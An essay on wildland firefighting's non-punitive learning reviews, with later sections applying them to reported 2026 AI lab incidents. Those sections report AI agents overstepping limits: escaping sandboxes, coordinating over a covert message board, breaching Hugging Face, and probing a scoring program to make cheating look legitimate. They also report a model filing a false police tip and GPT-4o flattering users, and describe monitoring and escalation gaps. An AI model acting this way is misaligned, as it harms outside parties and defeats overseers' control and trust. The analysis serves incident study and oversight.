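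The *learning review* is the part of this response meant to explain what happened. In his dissertation, *The Transformation of Accident Investigation*, Pupulidy (2015) recounts how he came to it from traditional investigation. He had investigated accidents for the Coast Guard before joining the Forest Service as a pilot who guided air tankers to their drops. The reports on his dead colleagues kept citing errors by the flight crew. He knew these people, and he had made mistakes himself while doing the same work. He calls the people a report blames "second victims" and argues that the search for a cause created them, even when nobody on the team intended it.

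### How a learning review works

NWCG's *Coordinated Response Protocol (CRP) and Learning Review (LR)* divides a review into four phases. A trained team travels to the scene, collects information, analyzes it, and delivers its reports to a review board. The team should collect as much information as it can before interpreting it, because an early theory affects what the team looks for next.

A traditional investigation team combines witness statements into a single factual account. Learning reviewers keep each person's version as a perspective, even where the versions conflict. Memory is unreliable, so some conflict is normal, and Pupulidy and Vesel think it can be informative. Reviewers might ask whether people realized at the time that they saw the situation differently and, if so, how they told each other.

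The Dolan fire in California shows why this might matter. In September 2020, it overran firefighters at the Nacimiento Guard Station, according to the U.S. Forest Service's *Dolan Fire Learning Review Narrative* (2023). Several people there had believed that nobody could defend the station. Others thought they could, because a crew had cleared vegetation, dug a line and laid hoses, and the station had survived earlier fires, as Wildfire Today reported. An investigator who knows the outcome will be tempted to side with the first group without examining the second group's reasons, which a crew at the next guard station may well share.

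That temptation is *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see a past outcome as more foreseeable than it was. It often appears in questions such as "Why didn't they stop?" Pupulidy and Vesel reply that people would have stopped if they had known an accident was coming. To answer the question, investigators would also have to explain something that never happened. Learning reviewers ask why each action made sense to the person at the time, and they are supposed to ask managers the same thing.

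This is a good way to start an interview, but it is less convincing as a principle, because almost anything a person does makes sense to them in some way. Knowing that a driver sped because he wanted to get home may help prevent the next crash, but it doesn't settle whether he was careless, and someone may still need to decide that.

Reviewers also choose their words carefully. English makes it easy to blame someone by accident, an effect Vesel studied for her master's degree. For example, "failed" in "the lookout failed to warn the crew" suggests that he could have warned them and chose not to. If the reviewers instead write that he was on another radio channel, readers learn something they can use. But careful wording, if overdone, can leave readers unsure who decided what.

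Next, the reviewers draw a map of the conditions that influenced people, without calling any of them causes. Pupulidy and Vesel give overtime pay as an example. Firefighters had admitted that overtime affected the risks they accepted, but investigators had trouble raising it because they could not prove that it had caused an accident. Calling it an influence let them discuss it. The danger is that almost anything can count as an influence.

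Focus groups are a partial safeguard. Reviewers show the story and the map to other firefighters and ask whether they see the same conditions in ordinary work. They then sort the conditions by whether the agency's leaders can change them, how long that would take, and whether it would do much good. After a fatal fire at Twisp River in Washington, the first learning review to involve several agencies held three focus groups, two with firefighters and one with the officials they work for. A focus group can show that a condition is common, but not that it contributed to a particular death, since a common condition is also present on days when nobody dies.

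Finally, the team may write different reports for different readers. When a tree killed a firefighter on the Lolo Peak fire, the U.S. Forest Service wrote a field report on the sawing and a second report on the wider system, including policy and economic pressures. It also wrote two reports after the El Dorado fire in California killed Charlie Morton, a hotshot squad leader, in September 2020. *El Dorado Incident* tells the story "as seen by those around him", and the *El Dorado Organizational Learning Report* covers problems that focus groups recognized from other fires. The two reports described weaknesses in policy and culture and a shortage of experienced firefighters, but did not blame any one person, tactic or policy, according to Firehouse's *CA Crew Boss was Trapped in 'Corner' Before Death*.

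Reports like these go to the Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center, which keeps a searchable public database of incidents. Crews can send it one-page accounts of close calls, or of something that worked well, without waiting for a formal review. A squad leader in Montana can look up how fire trapped Morton and discuss it with her crew before the season starts.

### A truck on the road to Powers

A review of a road accident shows the method's strengths and weaknesses. On 4 August 2023, a captain and five first-year firefighters from Crew 31 left Gold Beach, Oregon, in three trucks to return equipment to a depot in Powers. One truck went off the road and rolled. Ben Sapper, who was 21 and had been on the job for less than seven weeks, died in the back seat.

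The U.S. Forest Service's *Rogue River-Siskiyou Motor Vehicle Accident Fatality Learning Review* (2023) takes its facts about the crash from police reports. The truck was going 25 to 30 miles an hour and left the road in a straight line, with no sign of braking. The driver told an officer that he might have dozed off. His passengers had slept for most of the trip.

A traditional report might have given the driver falling asleep as the cause and recommended more training on fatigue. The learning reviewers went back several months and described the conditions the crew was working in:

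- Crew 31 was supposed to have 13 members. Both assistant crew boss jobs were vacant, a squad boss had resigned, and two other posts had no applicants. Employees blamed low pay and expensive housing.
- Sapper had replaced one of several recruits who quit. He started too late to fit in the driving course, and the crew was already short of qualified drivers.
- One of the crew's trucks had broken down, and the radio in a borrowed replacement didn't work. The crew used a handheld radio instead. It flew out in the crash, and the driver had to search for it before he could call for help.
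- The regional equipment depot was short of staff, so the forest relied more on small depots several hours apart.
- It was the crew's regular day off. They had worked 14 days on a fire, rested for three and gone back to work the day before.

This is much more useful than "the driver fell asleep". A manager can see how vacancies in one office led to long drives for another. But the reviewers don't say which of these conditions mattered most, or whether any did. The crew had just had three days off, and the reviewers don't discuss how much the driver had slept. The narrative has no section on causes or list of recommendations, though the reviewers ask near the beginning how the agency could make such an accident less likely.

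Most of the narrative is about what happened after the crash, where the problems are easier to fix. Nobody could find the key to the cabinet that held Sapper's emergency contacts. Some of the crew counted about seven support sessions and interviews in seven days. One said, "It felt like our wounds were being opened all over again." The Coordinated Response Protocol is supposed to prevent this. The acting forest supervisor and the district ranger, who had each been in their jobs for about a month, did not know what its initials stood for and could not find out online.

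The review also provides weak evidence, from a single case, that people sometimes speak honestly even when they could be punished. The most important fact about the crash, the driver's admission, came from a police interview. Without it, the learning reviewers would have had a much weaker account.

### Yarnell Hill

Yarnell Hill is a harder case because the people whose reasoning mattered most all died. Lightning started the fire near Yarnell, Arizona, on 28 June 2013. Two days later, the Granite Mountain Hotshots, a crew from the Prescott fire department, were working safely beside ground that had already burned. Their lookout, who was posted separately, survived. He left when the fire reached the trigger point he had chosen, and a passing crew picked him up.

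Wind from a thunderstorm then turned the fire around. The other 19 hotshots left the burned ground and headed for a ranch they could use as a safety zone. They went down into a bowl full of dense brush, where the fire cut them off and burned over them in their shelters. Investigators had almost no information on what the crew did in the half hour or so before its last radio calls, and nobody has established why they moved.

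Arizona's forestry division, which managed the firefighting, asked a team from several agencies to conduct a serious accident investigation, and the report came out that September. To avoid hindsight bias, the team gave an account of events and a separate discussion, and did not list causes in the usual sense. It found no sign of negligence, recklessness or violations of policy. It suggested that the crew probably thought they were moving from one safe place to another.

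The Arizona Division of Occupational Safety and Health enforces workplace safety law, so it had to decide whether an employer had broken that law. It commissioned an expert study, the *Granite Mountain IHC Entrapment and Burnover Investigation*, which covers fire behavior, weather and fatigue. In December 2013, on the division's advice, a state commission fined the forestry division $559,000. The commission found that managers had put buildings and pasture that nobody could defend ahead of firefighters' safety, and had kept crews in place after their tactics stopped working. The forestry division contested the decision and later settled.

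These findings are mostly about different people, so they conflict less than they seem to. The accident investigators asked whether the hotshots and those around them had acted reasonably given what they knew. The safety regulator asked whether the agency running the fire should have had crews there that afternoon. A crew can make understandable decisions in a place where its managers should not have left it. Still, the state commissioned the first report, and a reader would be unlikely to conclude from it that the state had done much wrong.

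Parrish, Clark and Holloway offer a third explanation, using Weick's work on Mann Gulch. They argue that the surroundings changed so chaotically that the crew could no longer learn from the results of their actions and lost their understanding of the fire. They emphasize the fire more than Weick did, and the ties between the men less. That fits a crew who had trained and worked together, unlike the near strangers at Mann Gulch. But the theory depends on what the men believed as they walked down, and there is hardly any evidence of that. They may have had a clear, shared, but wrong idea of where the fire was.

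A learning review mainly asks why the crew's decisions made sense to them at the time, and investigators can't reliably answer that here. They can describe what the crew could see and hear, and which choices were open to them. Beyond that, a sympathetic guess about the crew's reasoning is no better supported than a critical one. The regulator's question was easier to answer because the managers were alive and had left records.

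### Do reports without causes teach anything?

A report that names no cause is hard to prove wrong and easy to ignore. If reviewers list a dozen conditions without ranking them, a manager can fix the easiest one and say that the agency has learned. Without recommendations, nobody has to explain a year later why one wasn't carried out. The Forest Service also reviews itself. Its leaders or Congress could do something about low pay, vacant jobs and long drives, but these problems can seem beyond anyone's control if a report only lists them as conditions. Writing separate reports for different readers adds to the suspicion. In 2014, Wildfire Today had to correct its account of who would receive the version for "organizational leadership".

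Pupulidy and Vesel answer some of this. They say the Forest Service lost more than 400 firefighters between 1995 and 2015, and that the old investigations didn't produce substantive changes in operations or policy either. (The figure looks too high for one agency, since Pupulidy counts 1,075 deaths across all of wildland firefighting from 1910 to 2014.) They also say that investigators who had taken a course used to write recommendations that were meaningless or impossible to carry out. Reviewers now work out recommendations with people in the field, through the focus groups.

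Pupulidy and Vesel also argue that leaders remain responsible under the learning review. Before an accident, leaders are responsible for knowing how their organization really works, and ordinary accountability can apply to them. Afterwards, the organization is accountable for learning all it can. Pupulidy and Vesel still see a place for traditional tools, such as when investigators need to find the broken part in a helicopter's gearbox.

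The overtime example is their best argument, since a demand for proof did keep an important subject out of reports. But investigators can discuss possible causes without proving them, as long as they state how certain they are. They could write that fatigue probably contributed to the Crew 31 crash, that the vacancies may have, and that the broken radio only delayed the call for help. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, publishes a probable cause and recommendations without deciding who is legally at fault. It is also independent of the airlines. NWCG compares the phases of a learning review with the board's methods, but the Crew 31 narrative has neither feature.

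Pupulidy and Vesel's promise of accountability before an accident also depends on someone enforcing it. Seven years before Sapper died, firefighters used the Life First survey to warn the Forest Service about driving. A report on what managers did about that warning in those seven years would have been uncomfortable to write, but probably more useful to the next crew.

Treating every account as a perspective also has a drawback. Daniels's false story about shouting to his crew would have counted as one perspective. Learning reviewers might have noticed that other survivors remembered it differently, but the method gives them no particular reason to decide between the versions, even though that decision mattered a great deal to the families of the dead.

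### The rules in 2025 and 2026

The agencies publish their shared rules each year in a manual known as the Red Book. NIFC's *Reviews and Investigations* (2023) and the May 2026 edition agree on the main points. The Forest Service does not use serious accident investigations for its own accidents, and its learning reviews are "explicitly non-punitive". The same rules very probably applied under the 2025 edition, which came out on 15 January of that year, according to NWCG (2025). Interior's agencies do use serious accident investigations. When an accident involves both departments, the type of inquiry depends on who employed the victims, who was running the fire and whose land it was on. These are the main combinations in 2026:

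| Victims' employer | Who ran the fire | Whose land | Type of inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interior | Interior | Interior | Serious accident investigation |
| Forest Service | Forest Service | Forest Service | Coordinated Response Protocol |
| Interior | Forest Service | Forest Service | Serious accident investigation |
| Forest Service | Interior | Interior | Coordinated Response Protocol, plus an Interior management report |
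| Both | Either | Interior | Serious accident investigation |
| Both | Either | Forest Service | Coordinated Response Protocol, plus an Interior management report |

So if two firefighters died in the same way in the same national forest, a week apart, their deaths could lead to different kinds of inquiry because they had different employers.

A serious accident investigation team at Interior has 60 days to write two reports. The first goes to the Lessons Learned Center and contains facts about equipment and tactics, but no opinions, conclusions or recommendations. The second covers management, policy and personal performance, and recommends changes, but it is for internal use only. So the complaint about missing conclusions applies to Interior as well, because firefighters on other crews don't get to read the conclusions its investigators reach.

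The agencies have also tightened the rule on how they may use information from reviews. In 2023 they were supposed to use it only to prevent accidents, with an exception for plain facts. NIFC's 2026 edition drops that exception, which may reassure a firefighter who is worried about discipline. But Public Law 107-203 still requires the inspector general to investigate if fire traps and kills a Forest Service firefighter, and a witness who lies could still end up in court, as Daniels did.

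## How did AI labs miss their own early warnings?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. OpenAI staff had seen the beginnings of this behavior in late May and more of it in June and early July. OpenAI continued the testing anyway, except for a short break for repairs.

Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI itself. Its blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and a longer technical report both came out on 26 August 2026. They give many dates and decisions but very few reasons, so any explanation of why people decided as they did is partly guesswork.

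### A hacking test with the safeguards off

The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. Each agent works in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI meant to keep these agents away from the internet and from one another, but they all downloaded software packages from the same internal service.

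OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the safety systems it puts around its products. The model behind most of the trouble was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The company had trained it to be persistent and to work well with other agents.

Persistence is a problem when a task has no solution. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and the benchmark's developers had said that some might be impossible. Of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, 93 percent came from this unsolved group. The scores were an early hint that hundreds of agents would get stuck, but OpenAI seems to have looked into it only afterwards.

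### Who saw what

The behavior began during training. On 12 May, an agent needed a file that it couldn't reach, so it left a note on the package service asking for a copy. Other agents came across notes like this and added their own, and the service gradually became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through it. From then on, OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice:

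| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | OpenAI's accounts mention no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–6 July | The package service crashed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | They took it offline, canceled the agents' credentials, closed the known gaps and rebuilt it |
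| 7 July | Nothing new | They resumed the evaluations |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its own data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged odd activity involving the package service | Responders investigated and began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Stolen credentials linked the agents to Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation |

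On 8 July, the day after the restart, agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board. They were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and estimated that about 700 agents joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). A few agents wrote in their reasoning that the activity was unethical and stayed out of it, but nobody was reading their transcripts.

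The entry for 17 July shows that OpenAI did not yet suspect its own models. It contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, four days after its agents had finished the break-in. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because an intruder had taken them.

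### Could have or should have?

The decision on 27 June is the hardest to understand, because the responders knew roughly what was happening. OpenAI's technical report states that they linked the activity to an evaluation whose agents were using the package service as an improvised message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that stopping wasn't required. The blog post omits this decision.

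Investigators in a learning review would ask why that advice made sense to the staff. ExploitGym exists to make agents hack things, so an alert about hacking might have looked like a sign that the test was working. Agents also look for shortcuts all the time, and most of the shortcuts are harmless. As far as anyone knew, nothing had broken and nobody outside the company had been hurt. These explanations are speculation, because OpenAI has not published what the staff were thinking.

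OpenAI's technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its blog post says they "should have". OpenAI therefore acknowledges only in the blog post that someone ought to have responded earlier, not just that an earlier response was possible.

Both versions add "with the benefit of hindsight", and hindsight bias is a real danger here, since nobody on 27 June could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face. But "should" still seems the better word, because the responders didn't need to predict an attack. They had found that day that the agents weren't isolated, as OpenAI had meant them to be.

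### Why the signs did not add up

An unnamed internal team at OpenAI saw the message board in late May, and the on-call responders, who handle alerts, saw it on 27 June. When the package service crashed a week later, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know that the board existed or why it mattered, according to both of OpenAI's accounts. Those leaders decided what to do in July, and OpenAI hasn't explained why the information hadn't reached them. On-call staff usually change from week to week, so the person who handles the next alert may never learn what a colleague concluded about the last one.

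The responders in July also seem to have treated the problem as a security fault. They worked out how the intruder had taken control of the service, closed that route, and reported the flaw to the software's maker. This is good practice against an outside attacker, but the intrusion came from OpenAI's own test, and restarting the test put the same kind of agents back to work on the same impossible tasks. Rebuilding the service also happened to clear the message board, which may have made everything look normal again.

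Part of the prototype's training took place while the first message board was up. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for communicating through channels they weren't meant to use, which probably made them more likely to think of doing so during the test. Closing one gap wouldn't change that tendency, so someone had to ask why agents kept looking for gaps. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that such behavior doesn't fit neatly into its usual categories of safety or security incident.

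The July restart looks a lot like the South Canyon crew's return to work after each water drop. This comparison is an inference, and it is limited because OpenAI's responders fixed several real weaknesses before the restart, which is more than the water drops achieved.

OpenAI already had a tool that might have caught the problem. Its chain-of-thought monitors read the reasoning a model writes down as it works and flag anything suspicious. The company ran these monitors on many of its training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations, where agents had the fewest restrictions and nobody was watching them closely.

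OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so we can't infer from the estimate how the monitors would perform against something unfamiliar. An alert also has to lead to a decision, and on 27 June the monitoring tool worked but the run continued.

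People may have got used to such incidents. In a letter of 9 September published by his office (2026), Senator Blumenthal quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". He also asks how the company overlooked nearly 20,000 covert messages that agents had posted on public websites over several weeks. An anonymous remark in a magazine, repeated by a critic, is thin evidence about a company's habits, but it fits what happened at South Canyon, where frequent red flag warnings had lost their effect.

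OpenAI may have had a more direct warning as well as the series of odd events. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, mentions media reports that people had warned the company that its approach to training could lead to incidents like this one. The public record doesn't show who gave any such warning or who heard it.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI admits that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early signs contributed to the incident. Many of its changes are technical, such as stronger sandboxes and much tighter limits on internet access. It also paused some training and now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Its changes to how people make decisions are more relevant to fire crews.

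OpenAI is writing a list of escalation triggers, which are types of behavior that staff must report upward, and is setting a response for each level of severity. The examples in its technical report include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorized coordination between agents, and breaches of another company's security. All three happened before OpenAI understood what was going on, and the first two happened before July. With this list, the team that saw the message board in May would have known that they had to report it and whom to tell.

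The company also promises to settle who may pause or end a run, isolate a system, tell affected outsiders, and approve a restart. OpenAI does not say in either of its accounts who approved the restart on 7 July or what that person knew about the previous six weeks.

The most specific change is a time limit on responding to the most severe alerts. When a monitor raises one, it pages staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also aims to send notifications within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something, so up to about an hour could pass between detection and a pause.

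That would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took a little under 13 hours to get from running their first commands on one of Hugging Face's machines to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. A future model might be faster, and OpenAI is working on systems that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

The new rule also requires people to stop a run after an alert unless they can show that the alert is wrong, even if they think they can live with the problem. On 27 June, somebody had needed a reason to stop the run. Trigger points on a fire work in a similar way to the new rule.

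It is less clear whether the rule would have applied on 27 June. That alert came from a network tool and concerned activity inside OpenAI's own research systems, and someone would have had to class it as severe. The rule could also become less effective over time. If the monitors often stop expensive experiments because of false alarms, responders will learn to look for a quick reason to call an alert false, and half an hour is plenty of time to find one. OpenAI has not published how many alerts it gets or how many turn out to be real. When it announced these changes in August, it was still developing several of them.

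Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system, announced at the end of August, that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action and ends the task before alerting a person, so nobody has to decide to stop it. Stopping first is safer when the monitor is right. It makes false alarms more annoying, but losing one task is much less disruptive than halting a whole set of evaluations.

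### The update that tested well

In an earlier case at OpenAI, the warning did reach the decision-makers. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what had gone wrong in a 2 May post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

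Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new model thought its behavior felt slightly off. They were mostly bothered by its tone and style, and nobody named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that measured sycophancy, so the testers had no score to support their impression. The company released the update based on the favorable results and later called this the wrong decision.

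The testers' "slightly off" comment was a weak signal because it could have meant almost anything. They may have said similar things about updates that turned out fine. OpenAI hasn't said how often that happens, so we can't tell how much weight a manager should have given the comment.

The favorable numbers were weaker evidence than they looked, though. The update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main training signal that kept sycophancy in check, since people's ratings can favor agreeable answers. A model that has learned to please users will probably also do well in a trial that measures whether they are pleased. The testers' opinion was one of the few pieces of evidence that didn't depend on the model being likable.

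Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat behavior problems as a reason to block a launch, even if the evidence rested on judgment and the metrics looked good. This was the right lesson, but the trouble in 2026 arose in an internal test of a model that nobody planned to launch, so the rule didn't obviously apply.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, while OpenAI's agents were still loose in its network, a model at Anthropic did something much smaller that went unnoticed for much longer. Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test that involved inventing and performing tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model filled it in and sent it to the police, pretending to be someone who might have seen a person matching the description, although the page didn't contain one.

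Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. The ban on submitting "anything destructive" arguably covered a false murder tip, but no person was there to make that argument.

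The tip did no apparent harm, because the police system marked it as spam and no detective saw it. Anthropic came across it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it on 7 October and called the delay unacceptable. They complained that the company took two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). On these dates, Anthropic reported the tip nine days after noticing it. The 72-day delay in noticing it is more worrying, because a company can't report an incident it doesn't know about.

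Anthropic had been looking for a different kind of problem at the time. In July it scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to show METR, it realized that the scan had missed some transcripts, including those of a fourth incident, which happened in January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. A first pass covered about 481 million transcripts and picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The company found no other incidents of that severity.

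Anthropic published those results on 9 September, almost three weeks before it found the police tip. Despite its scale, the search was for break-ins, and filling in a public form isn't one. Anthropic had also deliberately given the model internet access in this test, so being online would not have looked odd. The January incident was similarly missed until somebody had to collect the records for an outsider, which suggests that preparing to explain your work to someone else is a good way to find the parts you never checked.

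Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers the tip and other actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In some cases, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on someone's server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or a token. Anthropic judged the harm minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It described most of the behavior as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it couldn't complete a task as given. In its investigation, OpenAI had found the same trait in its own agents.

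The company has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. This is stricter than a rule about pausing after an alert, and it makes sense because there was no alert in this case.

### METR's call for outside investigations

Both companies investigated themselves and decided what to publish. On 28 July, METR posted a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate incidents of this kind. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR proposes that AI companies keep a systematic log of cases in which agents act against people's intentions and examine the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations, or at least review them thoroughly. A METR report published in May had already described 44 incidents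 across the industry that could go in such a log.

An investigation would first establish what happened, including which models were involved, which safeguards were on, and whether the agents tried to deceive anyone. It would then look for the root cause, such as a stage of training that rewarded the behavior, and check whether the company's planned fix would address that cause. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, search the training data, and interview staff. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

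The Forest Service gave up looking for a single cause, but AI labs have reason to look for one. METR mostly wants to explain the models, and researchers can experiment on a model. They can put it back in the same situation hundreds of times, or retrain it without some of its data and see whether the behavior goes away. Nobody can do that with a fire crew. Pupulidy and Vesel accept the search for a broken part when a machine fails, and a model is closer to a machine in this respect.

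METR got part of what it wanted from OpenAI. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at the company over about three weeks. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts and invited them back twice when the first batches proved incomplete. Their findings differ from OpenAI's on at least one important question. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. METR concludes that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked, to make their cheating look legitimate. METR's explanation is more troubling, and it might not have come out if OpenAI had investigated alone.

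The investigation was less independent than the one METR had called for. OpenAI set the range of dates and could remove any non-public information except the scope and terms of the work. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that in some judgment calls it considered the risk that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. METR stands by its conclusions and says OpenAI removed nothing important to them, apart from cases it identifies. Still, an investigator who needs a company's invitation is in a weaker position than the inspector general who investigated the Thirtymile deaths.

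The scope also left out most of what OpenAI's staff did. METR did not look at the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. As far as the public record shows, nobody outside the company has asked the team from late May what it did with what it saw, or asked the on-call staff why they let the run continue on 27 June. METR's proposal includes interviews with staff, but its main questions are about why the model behaved as it did. The questions used in a learning review would be better suited to the staff's decisions in late May and on 27 June. In August, OpenAI said it was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early signs.

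## What pushes AI labs to keep going, and who can stop the work?

There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI ordered the on-call staff to let the test continue on 27 June. But a lab can put pressure on staff to continue without ordering them to, just as threatened houses and hazard pay put pressure on firefighters. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some important work for weeks at a time in 2026, but senior leaders seem to have made those decisions. An employee who thinks a run is dangerous can raise the alarm with some legal protection, but may not be able to halt the run.

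### Where the pressure comes from

Competition is the best documented source of pressure to keep going. TAO Daily's *Can speed and safety truly coexist in the AI race?* quotes Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, who described a "three-horse race" with Google and Anthropic and called the development of OpenAI's coding agent Codex a "mad-dash sprint". OpenAI had tripled its staff to more than 3,000 in a year, and he said everything breaks when a company grows that fast. Many of the staff would have been new to one another, like fire crews who first meet on the morning of a fire.

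The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework*, also lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

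A launch date also adds pressure to keep going. In 2024, an anonymous employee told The Washington Post that OpenAI had planned a launch party before it knew whether the product was safe to release. This is one person's account of one launch, but planning a celebration in advance could make people reluctant to delay a release.

The evidence about investors is more indirect. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over its plan to show advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it would label the ads and keep them from influencing answers, but she expected commercial incentives to gradually weaken those promises, according to Tech Brew (2026). Her complaint was about a product and doesn't show that any investor asked a lab to hurry a safety test. Still, investors have paid for chips and data centers, and delaying a model's release delays the revenue from it.

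The cost of chips pushes labs to keep going. According to a summary on Hacker News, French-Owen thought this cost shaped OpenAI's priorities more than anything else and made most other infrastructure spending look like a "rounding error". If a lab paid $2 an hour for each of 100,000 chips, leaving them idle for two weeks would waste about $67 million. A lab that pauses its main project can still use the chips for smaller experiments or for its customers. The delay to the project may be the larger loss, and it is harder to estimate.

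Ambition is the hardest pressure to document. French-Owen's account of OpenAI was largely favorable, and he thought people there had good intentions, but well-meaning people can still feel pressure to keep going. People who have spent months on a model want to see it work, and those who believe it will cure diseases may feel that a delay does harm. Respondents to the Forest Service's Life First survey described a similar pressure in crews' pride in finishing the job.

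Finally, people in a lab may believe that if they slow down, a less careful company will win. OpenAI has argued that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind, and said that pausing its own training put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Every lab might want all of them to slow down, yet refuse to go first. The argument could still be right even though it suits a company that wants to continue. Firefighters who turn down an assignment have the same problem when another crew accepts it.

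### "So busy sprinting"

David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", published in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, is the fullest recent account of this pressure from inside a lab. Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its *Preparedness Framework* and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) carries a Reuters summary of the essay.

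Robinson argues that OpenAI has done well by trial and error. It releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards, a process it calls "iterative deployment". He thinks this approach guarantees occasional failures, and that the failures are getting bigger as the models get more capable. His main example is the Hugging Face break-in. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

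He also says he never met a colleague who had worked on aircraft or nuclear reactor safety. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote (quoted in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

Robinson considered whether he should have stayed and pushed for changes, but he wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they rarely got to think about big changes, let alone make them. He concluded that much of the incentive for safety has to come from outside the company, according to TechCrunch's account of the essay.

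OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. A spokesperson said, "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", and listed improvements to security, monitoring and outside testing.

The reply is accurate. By then OpenAI had paused training twice, and that same week it had shelved the launch of a model called Astra because it failed the company's own safety tests, as Constantin reports. But Robinson was complaining about the weeks between pauses. Leaders can stop a large training run while the people under them still have no time to rethink how they work, and the pauses at South Canyon didn't change the plan either.

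His job may have given him an unusually strong sense of the rush, because the person in charge of safety reports faces a deadline with every launch. A researcher on a two-year project might describe the same company quite differently.

### People who left and people who stayed

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, left with the same complaint before Robinson did. When he resigned in May 2024, he accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

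The complaint extends beyond OpenAI. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. He gave no specific reason for leaving, so it is hard to know which events he had in mind.

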